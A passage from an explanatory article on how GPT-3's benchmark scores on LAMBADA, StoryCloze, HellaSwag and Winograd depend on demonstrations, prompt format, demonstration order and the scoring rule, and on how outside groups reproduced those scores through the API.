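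|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 15 | −3.7 | +10.2 | 43 |
| StoryCloze | 70 | +1.5 | +4.5 | 27 |
| HellaSwag | 20 | −0.8 | +0.4 | 2 |
| Winograd | 7 | +1.4 | +0.3 | 3 |

Only the few-shot gains on LAMBADA and StoryCloze are clearly larger than chance variation. The HellaSwag prompts had more demonstrations than the LAMBADA prompts, so the number of demonstrations does not explain this pattern.

Examples in the prompt helped far more on other benchmarks. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, they raised GPT-3's score from 14.4% to 41.5%, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, which they took as a possible sign that larger models are better at in-context learning. LAMBADA and StoryCloze fit that trend, but HellaSwag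 and Winograd do not.

### Learning a task or recognising it

"Learning" from a prompt could mean acquiring a new skill, recognising a task that the model can already do, or merely picking up the form of the answer. Probability theory helps to separate the first from the other two. Suppose the model is unsure which task *t* the text in front of it belongs to. Then

P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ P(*t* | prompt) × P(answer | *t*, item)

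If demonstrations only help GPT-3 recognise a task, they leave its skill at that task unchanged. Demonstrations can improve recognition on LAMBADA because they reveal an unstated rule, whereas HellaSwag has no such rule. The pattern of gains is therefore what we would expect if GPT-3 mostly recognised tasks and formats, but it does not rule out that the model also learned something new.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put sixteen solved items in the prompt, then replaced each correct answer with one drawn at random from the possible answers. If a model learns from these demonstrations which answer goes with which question, the random answers should ruin its performance. Across six language models, each scored in two ways, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

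Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. On two smaller open models, replacing the questions with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. With ordinary likelihood scoring, replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations without answers gave about the same scores as no demonstrations, or lower ones. The models were therefore using the kind of text, the kind of answer and the layout more than which answer went with which question.

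Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn new tasks from the prompt in the strict sense, but do if learning includes adapting to the format. Some of their results differ from the averages. In the worst case, random answers lowered the score by nearly 14 points. When every demonstration was wrong, one model lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. They also cite later work in which reversed labels substantially reduced performance. Correct answers therefore help on at least some tasks.

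Min and colleagues ran GPT-3 on six datasets, none of them among the four tests. The closest is COPA, the test of cause and effect. The same experiment on StoryCloze would replace half the endings in the demonstrations with the wrong ones. If most of the 4.5-point gain survived, GPT-3 would have been learning little more from the demonstrations than that a fifth sentence should end the story. On LAMBADA the experiment would be harder to interpret, because a random word after each arrow would show that the answer is a single word but also suggest that it has nothing to do with the passage. They left tasks with free-form answers to future work.

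### Prompts without examples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that if demonstrations mainly identify the task, which they call "task location", a good description should work as well. In their example of translation from French, ten sentence pairs cannot teach a model the language, so the model must have learned its vocabulary and grammar in training.

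They tested two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, through OpenAI's paid API. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The "simple colon" prompt has only the labels "French:" and "English:" before the sentences.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
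| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

With the simple colon prompt, ten examples added almost nothing. The zero-shot score in OpenAI's format therefore understated what the models could do.

The comparison with few-shot prompting is less convincing, because Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce OpenAI's results. They suggest that OpenAI had changed the API or used settings it did not publish. They also took Curie to be the 13-billion-parameter model, but it was probably the 6.7-billion one, for which OpenAI had reported 31.6 with one example and 36.4 with 64. Curie's 33.3 without examples is well above the 27.9 that Reynolds and McDonell got with ten examples, but below OpenAI's best score.

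A single example made the simple colon prompt worse on both models. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story and carried its content into the next translation. This could also explain why one example slightly lowered HellaSwag scores at every model size. A HellaSwag example is a short scene in plain prose, and nothing in it indicates that the next scene is unrelated.

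### The choice and order of demonstrations

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that few-shot scores could depend heavily on which examples the prompt contained and even on their order. Their main test was SST-2, in which a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. A small GPT-3 model got 88.5% right with one pair of example reviews, but 51.3% when they swapped the order of the two. With four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%.

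The model tended to repeat answers that were frequent in the prompt or came near its end. On a test of factual knowledge, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the demonstrations, although a repeat was correct for only a quarter of the questions. The largest GPT-3 model was fairly stable on SST-2, but its four-shot accuracy on CB, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, still varied widely, averaging 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.4 points.

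Zhao and colleagues did not use any of the four tests, and their results probably apply to some more than others. HellaSwag and StoryCloze have different endings for every item, so the model has no label to repeat. On LAMBADA, the model could repeat the word from the demonstration. This is another possible reason, besides the unfamiliar layout, that the score fell 3.7 points with one demonstration. Counting the wrong answers that match the demonstration's answer would be an easy way to check.

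OpenAI drew new demonstrations for each test item, so its scores do not show how much results vary between prompts. Someone using a single fixed prompt might have got a noticeably better or worse score.

How much a model gains from demonstrations also depends on how it was trained. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, compared zero-shot with five-shot accuracy on a range of tests. Five demonstrations added 5.3 points for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 6.0 for GPT-NeoX-20B, which had the same training data. Two models of similar size from another family, FairSeq, gained 0.5 and 1.8 points. Black and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. GPT-3's small gain on HellaSwag may therefore be partly due to how GPT-3 was trained, as well as to the test.

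### How much the scoring rule matters

Zhao and colleagues corrected for the model's preference for some labels by dividing each label's probability by the probability it received when "N/A" replaced the test item. OpenAI's rule for ARC divides by a similar baseline. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give another reason for such a division in *Surface Form Competition*.

In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also correct but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" can then get less probability than "puddle". Different wordings of the same answer split the probability, so an answer with many possible wordings is at a disadvantage.

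Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a short cue typical of the task, such as "because". They tested it on GPT-3 without demonstrations, using StoryCloze and HellaSwag among other datasets. These are the accuracies of the largest model, in per cent.

| Scoring rule | StoryCloze | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 79.3 | 57.6 |
| Average log-probability per token | 83.1 | 77.2 |
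| Probability divided by probability after a short cue | 84.0 | 53.5 |
| Summed log-probability after the short cue alone | 51.9 | 43.5 |

On HellaSwag, scoring each ending by the average log-probability of its tokens instead of the sum raised accuracy by almost 20 points, about fifty times the gain from twenty demonstrations. On StoryCloze, the same change added 3.8 points, nearly as much as the demonstrations did. The scoring rule also affects how much larger models seem to improve. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, the largest model in the API scored 23 points higher on HellaSwag than the smallest when they used the sum, and 36 points higher when they used the average.

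Dividing by an ending's probability without the context helped slightly on StoryCloze but lowered the HellaSwag score. Holtzman and colleagues looked at the items and concluded that HellaSwag depends less on whether an ending fits the context than on whether it makes sense in itself, which is the information the division removes. This agrees with the later audit, in which models answered many HellaSwag items from the endings alone.

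The last row of the table shows the results of such an answer-only test on GPT-3 itself. On HellaSwag, the model scored 43.5% without the context, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The 59% estimate from other models is higher, but it is based on per-token scoring, which also gives much higher scores with the context. On StoryCloze, GPT-3 scored 51.9% without the story, which is about chance. The style cues that the trained classifiers exploited evidently did not make the right endings more probable overall. The right endings are slightly longer, which lowers their summed scores, so averaging might reveal a small advantage. Even so, the result supports the higher estimate of how often GPT-3 used the story, about 75% of items rather than 55%.

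It is less certain that division helps because wordings compete. To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items in COPA. In an original item, the model might have to choose whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, it scores the same words, "the bar closed", after each cause. If competition had been lowering the score with the sum, reversal should have raised it. But the four GPT-3 models scored between 1.6 points lower and 1.0 point higher on the reversed items than with the sum on the originals. The largest model got 83.6% on the reversed items, against 85.2% with the sum and 89.2% with division on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the lower score than with division to the reversed items' less natural phrasing.

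*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot change a model's choice if all the text outside the list of options has less probability than the gap between the top two options, because reassigning that probability could not close the gap. A model can meet this condition when the answers are single words, but practically never when they are whole sentences. The two invented endings about Bob and the cashier, for example, together have about 0.002% of the probability. Competition is therefore always possible on StoryCloze and HellaSwag, though the 0.9-point difference between averaging and division on StoryCloze suggests that it lowered GPT-3's score only slightly there.

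Researchers still disagree about how best to correct for length. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, finds that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long answers, as the HellaSwag audit also found. Oostermeijer proposes "Bayesian accuracy", which calculates the probability of each option under an explicit assumption about typical answer length. It needs no further runs of the model and showed less length bias than either the sum or the average.

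### GPT-3 measured from outside

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so outsiders had to test it through the API. The API offered four models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and OpenAI at first did not state their sizes. EleutherAI, the research group behind lm-eval, ran them on several tests and compared the scores with those published in 2020. The closest matches were the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI later published a list that agrees on the three largest, according to a forum post titled *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*

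Several researchers had assumed the models were larger. Holtzman and colleagues label their GPT-3 models as having 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, but their results look wrong if those labels are correct. Their "2.7-billion-parameter" model scored 68.3% on StoryCloze, nine points below OpenAI's figure for that size. The discrepancy disappears if the four models were Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci.

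| Model | Assumed size | Probable size | StoryCloze through the API (%) | OpenAI's score for the probable size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 350 million | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 175 billion | 83.1 | 83.2 |

An independent group thus reproduced OpenAI's zero-shot StoryCloze scores to within 0.2 points at four model sizes, though it apparently didn't notice the match for the three smaller models. The small model that was so sensitive to the order of film reviews was probably Ada too, since Zhao and colleagues also list it at 2.7 billion parameters.

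For the largest model, the outside measurements compare with OpenAI's as follows. All are zero-shot accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Brown and colleagues | Holtzman and colleagues, per token | EleutherAI | Black and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | – | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 59.2 |
| StoryCloze | 83.2 | 83.1 | – | – |
| Winograd, 273 sentences | 88.3 | – | – | – |
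| Winograd, SuperGLUE version | 65.4 | – | – | 54.8 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | – | 70.2 | 69.9 |

The one very different HellaSwag score, 59.2%, almost certainly comes from the scoring rule. EleutherAI says its software reports two accuracies for multiple-choice tests, one based on the summed log-probability and one on the log-probability per byte. The 59.2% is close to the 57.6% that Holtzman and colleagues got with the sum, and the 78.1% is close to what they and OpenAI got with the average per token. Comparing the 59.2% with OpenAI's 78.9% could easily make the published score look inflated, even though both groups tested the same model.

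On LAMBADA, the outside scores are 1.0 and 1.4 points lower than OpenAI's, most likely because of a difference in what counted as the model's answer. OpenAI generally used beam search for free-form answers, which can recover a word whose first token was not the model's top choice, whereas lm-eval can require every token to be the top choice. The model doesn't seem to have been worse at the task, since EleutherAI measured a perplexity of 2.97, slightly better than OpenAI's 3.00. For Curie, the perplexity matched OpenAI's at 4.00, but accuracy was 1.8 points lower. The text version is an unlikely cause, because the official lowercased text lowered T0's score by 13 points, much more than these gaps.

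The gap is larger on the SuperGLUE version of the Winograd schemas, at 10.6 points, but that is only 11 of 104 items. The prompt may also have differed, and GPT-3's score on this set depended heavily on the format.

The model behind the API may have changed as well. EleutherAI assumed that OpenAI kept fine-tuning its API models. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) suspected in *OPT* that the API included safety controls the 2020 model lacked. The close agreement on StoryCloze, HellaSwag and Winogrande suggests any such changes had little effect on these tests.

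Zhang and colleagues at Meta also trained their own models, with up to 175 billion parameters, and tested them with OpenAI's prompts on 16 tasks, including HellaSwag, StoryCloze and Winograd. Their models roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks, both with and without demonstrations, and the exceptions they name do not include HellaSwag, StoryCloze or Winograd. On MultiRC, a reading test, they could not reproduce OpenAI's score even when they ran Davinci itself, so their procedure must have differed from OpenAI's in some way. A similar score from a separately trained model shows that the result was not unique to OpenAI's training run, but it does not verify GPT-3's own score.

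Researchers outside OpenAI tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and StoryCloze only zero-shot. Black and colleagues could not afford to run it with examples in the prompt, and Holtzman and colleagues did so only on two other datasets. The few-shot score of 86.4% on LAMBADA, the only one of the four tests on which GPT-3 set a record, therefore comes only from OpenAI's own measurement, as do all its scores on the 273 Winograd sentences.
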